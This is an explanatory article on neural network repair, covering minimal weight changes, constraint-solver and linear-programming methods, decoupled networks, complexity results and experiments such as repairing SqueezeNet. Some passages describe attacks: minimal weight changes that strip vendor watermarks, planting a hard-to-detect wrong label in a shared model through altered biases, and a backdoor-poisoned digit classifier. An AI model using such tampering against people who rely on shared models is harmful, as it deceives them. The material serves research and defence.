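# Neural network repair in software engineering and formal verification

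## What it means to repair a trained network

Neural network repair means changing a trained network, usually by adjusting its weights, to correct wrong outputs on certain inputs. The change should be as small as possible to preserve the rest of the network's behavior, most of which is presumably fine. Researchers in programming languages, formal verification and software testing developed the subject from about 2018 and took much of its vocabulary from software: a wrong output is a bug, the correction is a patch, and the statement of what the network should do is a specification.

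A feed-forward network is a function made of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix, adds a list of constants, and then applies a fixed non-linear function called the activation function. The matrix entries are the weights and the constants are the biases. Together they are the network's parameters, usually written θ, and training sets their values. The most important activation function here is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

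Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, use a network small enough to evaluate by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and no biases. The hidden layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂),

and the output layer, which has no activation function, computes

y₁ = h₁ − h₂ and y₂ = −h₁ + h₂.

The input (3, 4) gives hidden values (0, 2) and outputs (−2, 2). Used as a classifier, the network has one output per label and picks the label with the largest output (the *argmax*), so it assigns (3, 4) to label 2. Suppose the correct label is 1.

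### When a deployed network turns out to be wrong

Real cases have the same form with more numbers. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) start from SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 18 layers and 727,626 parameters. It correctly classifies 93.6% of images from nine classes of the ImageNet photo collection, but only 18.6% of a second set of photographs of the same classes, which modern classifiers commonly get wrong. It labels one photograph of a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence.

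One remedy is to add the bad photographs to the training data and train again. Retraining SqueezeNet took days or weeks on the hardware of the time, and the original data may no longer exist, for example because a company lost it or had to delete it under a privacy law. Retraining can also change the network's behavior on any input, so it may introduce new bugs.

Fine-tuning, which continues the training on a small set of newly found failures, takes less computation and doesn't need the old data, but it carries a higher risk of making the network worse on other inputs. When Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned SqueezeNet on 752 of the hard photographs, its accuracy on ordinary ones fell by 13 to 15 percentage points, depending on the settings. They chose those settings after a small manual search, so a longer search might have given better results. For the same reason, a failed attempt at fine-tuning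 doesn't show whether a good fix exists, since another learning rate might have found one.

### The problem, stated exactly

A repair specification has two parts: a *repair set* X of inputs and, for each input in X, a set of acceptable outputs. Write N(x; θ) for the output of the network on input x with parameters θ. The repair problem is to find new parameters θ′ that

minimise ‖θ′ − θ‖ subject to: N(x; θ′) is acceptable for every x in X,

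where the double bars stand for some measure of size. Sometimes X is a finite list, and the task is then *pointwise repair*. In *polytope repair*, X consists of one or more polytopes, which are bounded regions with flat sides. A line segment counts: Sotoudeh and Thakur take the line from a clear image of a digit to a foggy image of the same digit, so that the specification covers every density of fog in between. That is infinitely many inputs, and checking them one at a time is out of the question. (Methods for regions exploit the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, on each of which it computes a single linear function.)

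Most methods with proofs require the acceptable outputs to be expressed as linear inequalities. Classification requirements can always be written this way. "Classify this image as l" means that y_l is the largest output, so y_l − y_i > 0 for every i other than l. Ten labels give nine inequalities. In practice, specifications require y_l to exceed the others by a small margin, because the solvers work with ≥, which would otherwise allow a tie.

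Linear inequalities joined by "and" cannot express a choice between alternatives, such as a safety rule that permits an aircraft network to give either of two advisories. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore made the choice in advance, requiring at each point whichever of the two advisories the faulty network already scored higher. This rule is stricter than the original, so any network that meets it also meets the original, but it may rule out some easier repairs.

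A condition that is linear in the outputs need not be linear in the weights, and the weights are what one is solving for. If every weight of the small network may change, then y₁ contains products of altered output weights with ReLUs of altered hidden weights. The problem is NP-hard in general even when only a single layer may change. The output layer is the easy case. If only its weights change, the hidden values for (3, 4) stay at (0, 2). Call the changes to the two weights on h₂ c₁ and c₂. The outputs become

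y₁ = 2(−1 + c₁) and y₂ = 2(1 + c₂),

and y₁ ≥ y₂ holds exactly when c₁ − c₂ ≥ 2. Finding the smallest such change is a *linear program* (LP): minimise a linear quantity under linear constraints. Algorithms solve LPs in polynomial time, and good commercial software exists.

Harder cases need stronger tools, such as SMT solvers and verifiers. An *SMT solver* (satisfiability modulo theories) decides whether a logical formula that combines numerical constraints using "and", "or" and "not" has a solution. A *verifier* takes a network with fixed weights and a property, and tries either to prove that the property holds for every input in a region or to find a counterexample.

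### What counts as a small change

Two measures of a repair's size are common. The l₁ norm adds up the absolute changes to all the weights. The l∞ norm ("l-infinity") is the largest absolute change to any single weight.

The l₁ and l∞ norms lead to different repairs. Suppose an output is too low by 6, and the hidden values feeding it are 3, 2 and 1. Raising a weight by d raises the output by d times the corresponding hidden value. The smallest repair in l₁ raises the first weight by 2 and leaves the others unchanged. The smallest repair in l∞ raises all three weights by 1, since 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The total change is then 3 instead of 2, but no weight moves by more than 1. Minimizing l₁ therefore tends to change few weights, perhaps drastically, while minimizing l∞ tends to change many weights slightly.

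Goldberger and colleagues measured how such minimal changes affect a network's overall accuracy. They trained a small classifier of handwritten digits with 100 *watermarks*, which are secret inputs with odd labels that let a vendor recognise its own network when someone else is using it. For each watermark, they computed the smallest change to the 1,500 output-layer weights, under the l₁ and l∞ norms, that would overturn its label. This is an attack on the watermark, but it uses the same mathematics as repair. In the example they plotted, the l₁ solution changed one weight and the l∞ solution changed nearly all of them. The network began at 97% accuracy. After an l∞ change, its accuracy was always between 86% and 88%. After an l₁ change, it was 94% on average but 56% in the worst case. This is one small network, so the result doesn't settle the choice of norm, but it suggests that an l₁ change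 can sometimes do much more damage than the average indicates.

Both the l₁ and l∞ norms can be minimised with a linear program if the rest of the problem is linear. Goldberger and colleagues write that the absolute values in the l₁ norm prevent this, but Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that auxiliary variables can replace them. Each change d gets a variable t with t ≥ d and t ≥ −d, and the program minimises the sum of all the t's. For l∞, a single t shared by all the changes is enough.

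### Small in the weights, large in the behaviour

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reason for minimising the change to a network, which is to limit the damage to what it already does correctly. This is a sensible hope, but no theorem shows that minimising the change limits the damage.

Even the smallest repair can change the labels of many other inputs, as the small network shows. The smallest l∞ repair of its output layer is c₁ = 1 and c₂ = −1, which sets both weights on h₂ to zero. The outputs are then y₁ = h₁ and y₂ = −h₁. They tie at (3, 4), and a slightly larger change gives that point label 1. Since h₁ is the output of a ReLU, it is never negative, so y₁ is at least as large as y₂ on every input. Ties aside, the repaired network therefore never gives label 2, though the original gave it to (1, 0), (2,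 1) and a large part of the plane. Minimizing the l₁ norm instead does not help, because every repair with c₁ − c₂ = 2 leaves the same difference between the outputs, 2h₁.

Two hidden neurons are an extreme case, and a large network has far more room to fix one input without disturbing the rest. But other inputs still pass through the altered weight, and the change shifts each of them in proportion to the value passing through that weight. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) therefore treats global side effects as a weakness of both retraining and direct changes to weights. In *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021) address this by minimising the network's original training error on a sample of data, along with the size of the change. This targets the side effects directly, but only people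 who still have such data can use it.

### Judging a repair

Minimality is only a stand-in for good behaviour, so researchers also measure the behaviour itself. Nawas, Tao and Thakur define the three standard measures in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*. In an invented example, engineers use 200 foggy photographs to repair a traffic-sign classifier that fails in fog. The repaired classifier gets 190 of them right, an *efficacy* of 95%. On 5,000 ordinary photographs outside the repair set, accuracy falls from 96% to 94.5%, a *drawdown* of 1.5 points (papers on knowledge editing, a related area of machine learning, use the terms locality or specificity). On 1,000 other foggy photographs, also outside the repair set, accuracy rises from 20% to 55%, a *generalization* of 35 points.

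Sotoudeh and Thakur would not call this a repair, because they use the word only when efficacy is 100%. The other two numbers depend on which photographs the engineers set aside, and sometimes there is no sensible set to choose. Sotoudeh and Thakur reported no generalization figure for the hard SqueezeNet photographs, because those images share no feature that a repair could carry over to new ones.

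A repair method is *sound* if every network it returns meets the specification. It is *complete* if it finds a repair whenever one exists in the class of changes it considers. A complete method for changes to one layer may therefore correctly report that no such repair exists, even though a change to two layers might work. The method of Nawas and colleagues is sound but, as they state, incomplete.

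When the repair set is a finite list of inputs, it is easy to check that a repair is sound by running the repaired network on each input and checking the output. Nawas and colleagues even count fine-tuning as provable repair if it continues until the network is correct on the whole list, although it may never reach that point. Mathematical proof is worth the effort when the repair set is a region, or when someone needs to know that no smaller repair exists or that no repair exists at all.

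### Where the field came from

Neural network repair grew partly out of automated program repair, in which a tool locates the faulty part of a program and tries edits until the program passes its tests. The analogy is limited because a single weight means nothing by itself, whereas a programmer can read a faulty line of code and recognise it as wrong. *PRUNE* (2025), a paper on making networks unlearn data, identifies fault localisation as the step that is harder in networks than in programs. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) classes a tool that debugs the training code as program repair, and reserves the term "model repair" for work on the trained network.

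Network repair also grew out of network verification. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it outputs zero), so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations, and early tools that worked through these could handle only some 10 to 20 hidden nodes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLU constraints by letting them be violated temporarily and splitting into the two cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues applied it to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, with 300 ReLUs in each. They proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. At least one network broke a safety property, which raised the question of what to do about it. As late as 2021, Refaeli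 and Katz wrote in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* that removing errors had received less attention than finding them.

The earliest attempts that Goldberger and colleagues cite date from 2018 and 2019. Kauschke and Fürnkranz left the faulty network unchanged and added decision trees that determine when to use a patch instead. Sotoudeh and Thakur searched for small corrections with an optimising variant of SMT solving. Goldberger and colleagues reversed the usual verification problem, in which the weights are fixed and the verifier looks for a bad input, by fixing the bad inputs and searching for new weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur published their linear-programming method in 2021.

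Some of this work involves no proofs. A survey by You and colleagues collected 36 approaches, 72% of them from software-engineering or formal-methods venues, though that share partly reflects the survey's software-engineering perspective. Eleven of the 36 retrain the network, often on extra or better-chosen data. Two lines of work stand out among the approaches that modify the weights directly. One writes the specification as constraints and gives them to a solver, which yields a guarantee but limits the size of problem it can handle. The other searches heuristically. Arachne, a typical example, ranks weights by how much more they affect the failing inputs than the passing ones. It then tries new values for the top-ranked weights using differential evolution, a search that builds better candidates from a population of earlier ones. Arachne needs no solver, but it doesn't prove that its result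 is minimal or establish whether a repair exists when the search finds none.

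## Finding the smallest change exactly with constraint solvers

To express a repair as an SMT problem, one writes out the network's computation on every input in the repair set, with an unknown change added to each weight, and requires the outputs to satisfy the given inequalities. Each input needs its own copy of the computation, but all copies share the same unknown changes.

Papusha, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Incorrect by Construction*, write v = ReLU(u) as two implications: if u > 0 then v = u, and if u ≤ 0 then v = 0. The solver has to determine which one applies for every neuron on every input. With 50 neurons and 10 inputs, there are 500 case splits and up to 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations.

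If weights in more than one layer can change, the unknowns also multiply each other. In the small network of the previous section, let the weight from x₁ to h₁ become 1 + a and the weight from h₁ to y₁ become 1 + c. On the input (3, 4), whenever h₁ is active, y₁ contains (1 + c)(3(1 + a) − 8), which includes the term 3ac when expanded. Each further layer of free weights raises the degree by one. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that giving the whole problem directly to an SMT solver quickly becomes infeasible, even for networks with very few nodes.

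### One layer at a time

Goldberger and colleagues avoid the products by changing the weights of only one layer. For a given input, the earlier layers produce the same numbers as before, and the later layers keep their old weights. The unknown changes therefore pass through the later layers just as an input would. Goldberger and colleagues build a second network that takes the weight changes as its inputs, and give it to an ordinary verifier.

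For the small network at (3, 4), let a₁ and a₂ be the changes to the two weights into h₁, and b₁ and b₂ the changes to the two weights into h₂. Then

h₁ = ReLU(3a₁ + 4a₂ − 5) and h₂ = ReLU(3b₁ + 4b₂ + 2),

with y₁ = h₁ − h₂ and y₂ = −h₁ + h₂ as before. The question for the verifier is whether four numbers between −δ and δ exist for which y₁ exceeds y₂ by some margin, say 0.1.

Since y₁ − y₂ = 2(h₁ − h₂), h₁ must exceed h₂ by at least 0.05. Each hidden neuron can be active or inactive, which gives four cases, each a linear program. If h₁ is inactive, there is no solution, because h₁ is then zero and h₂ is never negative. If h₁ is active, 3a₁ + 4a₂ must be at least 5.05. When no weight changes by more than δ, that sum is at most 7δ, so δ must be at least 5.05/7, or about 0.721. A change of this size is enough, because adding it to both weights into h₁ switches h₁ on, and subtracting it from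 both weights into h₂ switches h₂ off. Without the margin, the smallest "repair" would be only 2/7, which switches both neurons off and leaves the outputs tied at zero.

No ReLU follows the output layer's weights, so changing them requires no case splits, and the linear program from the previous section finds a smallest change of 1.025 with the same margin. Changing the earlier layer allows a smaller repair in this example, but the solver has to search through the ReLU cases to find it.

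The verifier only checks whether a given value of δ works, so Goldberger and colleagues find the smallest change by binary search. Here, δ = 1 works, 0.5 fails, 0.75 works, and 0.625, 0.6875 and 0.71875 fail, so the minimum lies between 0.71875 and 0.75. Each further query halves this interval. If the verifier is sound and complete, so is this procedure, up to the tolerance at which the search stops.

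When the repair set has several inputs, the verifier receives one copy of the constructed network for each input, joined into a single network. The verifier's running time can grow exponentially with the size of this combined network. Layers near the output are easier to repair because fewer ReLUs come after them.

### Watermarks and aircraft networks

Goldberger and colleagues implemented this with Marabou, a network verifier, and Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear programs. The digit classifier in their watermark experiments had one hidden layer of 150 neurons. Overturning a single watermark took a change of 0.30 to 0.38 in the l∞ norm, or 21.6 to 35.9 in the l₁ norm. The smallest change always changed the watermark's label to the one that had previously scored second-highest. A vendor who wants a durable watermark should therefore look for inputs with a large gap between the top two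 scores.

With the l∞ norm, Gurobi found changes that removed all 100 watermarks at once, but average accuracy fell from 97% to 5%. Removing only five watermarks lowered it to 59%. With the l₁ norm, average accuracy was still 86% after removing five, but the computation was too slow to remove more. The encoding may be partly responsible, since Goldberger and colleagues gave Marabou the absolute values directly instead of replacing them with auxiliary variables.

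One l₁ run that targeted five watermarks removed 80 of the 100, with no significant loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. A repair can therefore change a network's answers on many inputs without affecting the usual drawdown figure, if those inputs look unlike the ones in the drawdown set.

In the second experiment, Goldberger and colleagues tried to repair an actual fault. One of the ACAS Xu networks violated a property that requires it, under certain conditions, to advise a weak turn or no turn. The property covers a whole region of inputs, so they alternated between repairing the network on a list of known bad inputs and using the verifier to find another one to add. The first two repairs each changed a single output-layer weight, and the third changed two, all by roughly 0.003 or less. The bad inputs lay fairly far apart, which suggests that the fault was not minor. They stopped the run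 after several days, while Marabou was still checking the third repair. They had removed some violations but hadn't proved that none were left.

Sotoudeh and Thakur later wrote that this method could repair only three points even after a few days, whereas theirs repaired entire polytopes for the same ACAS Xu network in under thirty seconds. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the run ended while the verifier was checking a five-dimensional region, so the few days don't measure how long it takes to repair three points. Sotoudeh and Thakur also repaired ten two-dimensional slices of that region rather than the whole region, and they used a "decoupled" network, which has a different architecture from the original. Even so, the gap in speed is very large.

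### Splitting the network to change several layers

Changing only one layer can rule out the smallest repair. Refaeli and Katz's tool, 3M-DNN, changes several layers without multiplying unknowns together. It cuts the network into parts at chosen *separation layers*, assigns target values to those layers for each faulty input, and then solves a one-layer repair problem for each part.

Refaeli and Katz's toy network has one input and three hidden layers of two neurons each. On the input 1, the second hidden layer has the values (0.01, 100), the third has (10, 1), and the outputs are (11, −11). The repair should make the second output larger than the first by a margin of 0.1. The smallest repair confined to one layer changes an output weight from 1 to −1.21, a change of 2.21 in the l₁ norm. Refaeli and Katz instead split the repair in two by requiring the second hidden layer to have the values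 (0, 100). The first part of the network can produce these values if one weight changes from 0.01 to 0, which also turns the 10 in the third layer into 0. The second part then needs a change of only 2.1 to one output weight, for a total of 2.11.

An even smaller repair exists. Raising the same early weight from 0.01 to 0.05 turns the 10 into 50, so changing an output weight attached to that neuron has a much larger effect. Changing that output weight by 2.042 then corrects the label, for a total change of 2.082. To find this repair, the tool would have to propose the value 0.05 at the separation layer, out of infinitely many possible values. The size of the repair also isn't a convex function of the proposed values, so a search that always moves downhill can get stuck.

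3M-DNN therefore searches a grid of values by random sampling, by greedy steps to the neighbor that needs the smallest change, or by Monte Carlo tree search, which also explores options that look worse at first. When time runs out, it returns the best repair it has found. That repair is sound if the one-layer solver is sound, but the method is incomplete and doesn't guarantee the smallest change.

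Changing two layers instead of one brought only a tiny measured benefit. Refaeli and Katz ran 2,000 single-input repairs on a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 20 neurons each. The average l∞ change was 0.0305 with two layers and 0.0307 with one, and average accuracy after repair was 93.97% and 93.94%, respectively. The one-layer method usually found its minimum within a minute, while the two-layer search took longer. To save time, they let the one-layer method change only the network's last layer and the two-layer method change only the last layer of each part of the network, so a fuller search might gain more. A single three-layer run with a one-hour limit found a change of 0.251 and left accuracy at 88.6%.

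### Freeing fewer parameters

Papusha and colleagues avoided the products differently, by changing only the biases. A bias is added to a neuron's input and does not multiply anything, so the constraints stay linear even when the biases of every layer change at once, although the case splits remain.

Papusha and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier with 33 hidden neurons. Ten correctly classified digits had to keep their labels, one image of a 1 had to become a 7, and no bias could move by more than 0.25. The SMT solver Z3 took four hours to find a solution. When they rounded the network's parameters to 10 bits, each call took 30 minutes. All eleven labels are guaranteed, but accuracy on all digits fell from 93.0% to 87.4%, and on the 1s from 97.6% to 73.9%. They chose a wrong label to show that the technique can plant an error in a freely shared model as well as guarantee a correct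 answer. The altered biases looked so much like the originals that such tampering might be hard to detect.

*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) lets only a few suspicious weights change. It ranks the weights leading into a neuron by the average size of the value flowing through each weight on failing inputs, minus the same average on passing inputs. It then gives the top-ranked weights to the Z3 solver as unknowns.

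At the output layer, the constraints can require the correct label directly. At a middle layer, Usman and colleagues instead learn from data which pattern of active and inactive neurons usually accompanies the correct label, and require the failing inputs to produce that pattern. In their worked example, the pattern for the correct class has a certain neuron switched off, but on the failing input that neuron receives 2 × 2.5 − 1.5 × 2.75 = 0.875, so it is on. Changing the second weight by d makes this 0.875 + 2.75d, which is at most zero when d is −0.32 or lower. They use −0.4, and the network then outputs the correct label.

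Requiring a pattern selects one branch of the case split in advance, which leaves only linear inequalities to solve. Because the pattern is only a regularity in the data, a repaired input is likely but not certain to get the correct label.

NNrepair also solves a separate problem for each class and then combines the resulting networks, for example by taking the most confident one. A guarantee for one of these networks may not hold for the combination. Its best result was on a digit classifier that an attacker had poisoned so that a white square in the corner of an image triggers the label 7. Accuracy on images with the square rose from 10.4% to 55.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 3.1 points. The largest network had 890,000 parameters and classified small color photographs from CIFAR-10. Repair raised its accuracy on ordinary images by 0.16 points from 81.04%. Z3 solved the constraints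 in less than a minute per class, but generating them took 15 to 60 minutes.

### How hard the problem is

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Deciding whether a change of at most δ to one layer can repair the network on a finite list of inputs is in NP. The certificate can be a list of the active ReLUs for each input, and a linear program can then check whether a repair within δ exists with those ReLUs active.

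Sotoudeh and Thakur state that one-layer repair is also NP-hard, citing Goldberger and colleagues, whose construction reduces repair to verification. That shows that repair is no harder than verification, but proving hardness requires a reduction from verification to repair. Such a reduction can start from any network and any box of inputs to be verified, and add a new first layer that always receives the number 1. The weights of this layer replace the old inputs. Adding a constant to each weight keeps the new ReLUs active, and the next layer can subtract it again. A bounded change to these weights can then produce a certain output exactly when some input in the box can, and deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete. The argument does not apply to repairing the output layer, because no ReLU comes after it.

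Repairing a region is harder to classify, because the new weights have to work for every input in it. In the September 2026 preprint *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm considers two versions of the problem. In both, linear inequalities define the input region and the acceptable outputs, and at most k parameters may change. The limit k does not restrict the size of the changes, but a separate condition on the allowed values can.

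If the new values must come from a finite grid, Wurm proves that the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ ("sigma-two-P"), the class of questions of the form "is there a short X such that, for every short Y, a quick check succeeds?" X is the set of new weights, and Y is a possible counterexample. Someone who guessed the right weights would still have to solve a full verification problem to confirm them.

If the weights can be arbitrary real numbers, the problem lies in ∃∀ℝ, the class based on the exists-forall theory of the reals. The question is still whether some X passes a check for every Y, but X and Y are now lists of real numbers and the check is a system of polynomial equations and inequalities. Polynomials arise even when only one layer changes, because the unknown weights multiply inputs that are now unknown too.

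Both results are upper bounds. Wurm conjectures, but does not prove, that region repair is complete for these classes, meaning as hard as any problem in them. He also points out that a tool that searches over real-valued weights and then rounds them has switched from one version of the problem to the other. A proof about the unrounded weights may not hold for the rounded ones, so the final network needs its own check.

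### When exact solving is worth the cost

If changing the output layer is enough and the requirements are linear, exact solving takes little computation, so there is little reason to accept an approximate answer. For earlier layers, the experiments suggest that exact solving is limited to perhaps a hundred neurons and a handful of inputs. Papusha and colleagues think their method could be useful for networks of about this size that perform simple autonomous control.

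Within that range, a solver can prove that a change is the smallest possible or that no change will work, which a heuristic search cannot. A vendor measuring how much tampering a watermark survives needs the smallest change that removes it, because any larger figure would overstate the protection. If the solver proves that no change to a given layer will work, an engineer can stop trying to repair that layer. SMT solvers also accept requirements that contain an "or", so an engineer can permit either of two aircraft advisories without choosing one beforehand.

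## Correcting a list of inputs with a linear program

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the search through ReLU cases by fixing in advance, for every input, which neurons are active. Repairing any single layer then becomes a linear program. Their tool, PRDNN, repaired the image classifier SqueezeNet on 752 photographs at once, far more than earlier solver-based methods could handle. The drawback is that the repaired network is no longer an ordinary feed-forward network.

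### The two jobs of a weight

Sotoudeh and Thakur explain the idea on a network with one input x and three hidden neurons. The first hidden neuron is active only when x is negative and plays no part in what follows. The other two compute

h₂ = ReLU(x) and h₃ = ReLU(x − 1),

and for positive x the output is y = −h₂ + h₃. When x is between 0 and 1, only h₂ is active and y = −x. When x is above 1, both are active and y = −x + (x − 1) = −1. The network therefore has two linear regions for positive inputs, with a boundary at x = 1.

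Increasing the weight from x to h₃ from 1 to 2 changes the output from −1 to x − 1 where both neurons are active. It also moves the boundary between the regions, because h₃ now switches on earlier, at x = 0.5. A single weight therefore helps determine both the function inside a region and where the region begins.

Moving boundaries make repair hard. If the weight into h₃ is w, the output at x = 0.75 is −0.75 + ReLU(0.75w − 1). The output stays at −0.75 until w reaches 4/3, then starts to rise. A linear program can't represent that bend, and a large network has many such bends.

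### Two copies of the weights

A *decoupled network* has two copies of the weights. One copy, the *activation channel*, determines which neurons are active, and the other, the *value channel*, computes the output. To evaluate the network on an input, one first runs the activation channel like an ordinary network and records which neurons are active. One then runs the value channel on the same input. If a neuron's counterpart in the activation channel was active, the neuron passes its input on, even if that input is negative. Otherwise it outputs zero, even if its input is positive.

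As long as both copies are identical, every value neuron receives the same number as its counterpart, so the decoupled network computes the same function as the original. The repair then changes only the weights of one layer in the value channel.

The output is exactly linear in those weights. For a fixed input, the layers before the altered one produce the same numbers as before, and the altered layer multiplies these numbers by its weights. The activation channel receives nothing from the value channel, so every later neuron stays on or off as it was. A neuron that stays on passes its input through unchanged, and one that stays off outputs zero. Both operations are linear, and so is multiplication by the fixed weights of the later layers. If Δ is the list of changes to the layer's weights, then

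N′(x) = N(x) + JΔ.

Here J is the *Jacobian*, a table with one row for each output and one column for each weight in the layer. Each entry is the derivative of its row's output with respect to its column's weight. The software used to train networks can compute these derivatives automatically.

In an ordinary ReLU network, the same equation holds only for small weight changes. In one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's examples, a layer of two ReLU neurons receives the input (1, 2), and the sums entering the neurons are 5 + Δ₁ + 2Δ₂ and −5 + Δ₃ + 2Δ₄. The Jacobian gives the outputs as 5 + Δ₁ + 2Δ₂ and 0. These outputs are correct for changes of any size in a decoupled network, but in an ordinary network only while the first sum stays positive and the second stays negative.

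The argument holds only if a single layer changes, since free weights in two layers would multiply each other again. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest repairing several layers one after another or using a solver for quadratic constraints, but leave both for future work.

### The algorithm line by line

The algorithm takes a network N, the number i of the layer to repair, and a list of inputs X. For each input x it also needs the linear inequalities that the output must satisfy, written as A·N′(x) ≤ b, where A is a matrix and b a list of numbers. The ten lines of Sotoudeh and Thakur's pseudocode amount to the following:

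1. Start with an empty list of constraints.
2. Make two copies of N.
3. Join them into a decoupled network N′, which so far computes the same function as N.
4. Go through the inputs in X, and carry out lines 5 and 6 for each.
5. Compute the Jacobian J of the output with respect to the weights of value layer i.
6. Add the constraint A·J·Δ ≤ b − A·N(x). This is the requirement A·(N(x) + JΔ) ≤ b with the known numbers moved to the right.
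7. Give all the constraints to a linear-programming solver and ask for the smallest Δ in the l₁ or l∞ norm.
8. If the constraints have no solution, stop and report that this layer has no repair.
9. Otherwise, add Δ to the weights of value layer i.
10. Return N′.

The linear program has one unknown for each weight in the layer, auxiliary variables for the norm, and one constraint for each required inequality. A classifier with nine classes needs eight inequalities per image, so 752 images need 6,016 inequalities. Solving the program takes polynomial time, as does computing the Jacobian for all common activation functions.

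### Two inputs worked in full

The network above gives N(0.5) = −0.5 and N(1.5) = −1. Suppose the specification requires the output at 0.5 to lie between −1 and −0.8, and the output at 1.5 to lie between −0.2 and 0.

The repair may change the first layer. Let Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the weights from x to the three hidden neurons, and Δ₄ the change to the bias of h₃, which is −1. At x = 0.5 only h₂ is active, so the output is

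−0.5(1 + Δ₂) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂.

At x = 1.5 both h₂ and h₃ are active, so the output is

−1.5(1 + Δ₂) + 1.5(1 + Δ₃) + (−1 + Δ₄) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄.

The coefficients of the changes are the rows of the Jacobian: (0, −0.5, 0, 0) for the first input and (0, −1.5, 1.5, 1) for the second. The specification becomes

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.8 and −0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0.

The first pair of inequalities requires Δ₂ to lie between 0.6 and 1. Raising Δ₂ lowers the output at 1.5, which is already too low, so the best choice is the smallest permitted value, 0.6. The second pair then requires 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ to be at least 1.7. The l₁ norm counts every unit of change equally, but a unit of Δ₃ raises the output by 1.5, while a unit of Δ₄ raises it by only 1. The solver therefore leaves Δ₄ at zero and sets Δ₃ to 1.7/1.5, or about 1.133. Δ₁ also stays at zero.

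The weights into h₂ and h₃ are now 1.6 and about 2.133. The repaired network outputs −0.8 at 0.5 and −0.2 at 1.5, each at the edge of its permitted interval, as expected from a smallest change. Under the l∞ norm, the solver would spread the second correction over Δ₃ and Δ₄ and set both to 0.68.

These weights work only in the decoupled network. In an ordinary network with the same new weights, h₃ would receive 2.133 × 0.5 − 1, or about 0.067, at the input 0.5. It would switch on and raise the output to about −0.733, outside the permitted interval. In the decoupled network, the activation channel still has the old weights, so h₃ stays off at that input.

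### What the guarantee covers

If the algorithm returns a network, the network meets the specification on every input in the list, and no smaller change to that value layer would achieve this. If it returns nothing, no change to that value layer can make the network meet the specification on all of those inputs.

This algorithm runs in polynomial time, even though repairing one layer of an ordinary network is NP-hard, because it searches a different set of networks. The smallest repair it finds may therefore be smaller than any repair of the ordinary network. The two-input network from the first section, which mislabels (3, 4), is an example. With a margin of 0.1, the smallest ordinary repair of its hidden layer changes weights by up to 0.721. In the decoupled version, the neuron h₂ stays on at (3, 4) however its value weights change. Lowering both of these weights by 0.293 gives h₂ the value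 −0.05, which it passes on unchanged. The outputs become 0.05 and −0.05, and the label is correct. An ordinary ReLU would have turned −0.05 into zero, leaving the outputs tied.

A decoupled network can also lack a repair that an ordinary network has. Tao and colleagues give an example with three inputs, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, that lie in the same linear region of a small network. The output must be at most 0.4 at the first, at least 0.5 at the second and at most 0.5 at the third. Inside a linear region the output follows a straight line, so its value at 3 is the average of its values at 2.5 and 3.5. That average can be at most 0.45, which is below the required 0.5. Changing the value weights of any layer can't help, because the activation channel keeps the three inputs in the same region. The ordinary network can be repaired because changing its weights can move a region boundary between the inputs.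 A result of "no repair" therefore rules out only a repair of that layer in the decoupled network, and the original architecture may still be repairable.

### Tanh, sigmoid and other activation functions

ReLU is convenient because a neuron is simply on or off. For a smooth activation function f, such as tanh or the logistic sigmoid, the value channel uses a tangent line instead. If a neuron in the activation channel receives the number u, its counterpart in the value channel turns its own input z into

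f(u) + f′(u)(z − u),

where f′(u) is the slope of f at u. For tanh and u = −1, this is about −0.762 + 0.420(z + 1). Before the repair, z is also −1 and the result is exactly tanh(−1). After the repair, z may be different. If it is 0, the neuron outputs about −0.342, although tanh(0) is 0. If it is 5, the neuron outputs about 1.76, which tanh itself can never reach.

None of this weakens the guarantee, because the tangent line isn't an approximation that the algorithm hopes will be accurate. It is the repaired network's actual activation function for that input. The line depends only on the activation channel, so the output is still exactly linear in any one value layer. ReLU follows the same rule: its tangent is the line z when u is positive and zero when u is negative. At u = 0 there is no unique tangent, and Sotoudeh and Thakur always choose the zero line. For a finite list of inputs any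 line through the right point would do. (Applying the same tool to whole regions requires piecewise-linear activation functions.)

The method also works for convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at many positions in an image. Each shared weight has one column in the Jacobian, which sums the weight's effects at all those positions.

### SqueezeNet and the hard photographs

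In the largest pointwise experiment of 2021, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet on the hard photographs mentioned in the first section, from the Natural Adversarial Examples collection. Sinitsin and colleagues had also used this collection in their machine-learning paper *Editable Neural Networks*. Sotoudeh and Thakur took the first nine of its 200 classes in alphabetical order and removed SqueezeNet's outputs for all other classes. The network already classified about 140 of the 752 photographs in these nine classes correctly, and the repair had to preserve those answers and correct the rest.

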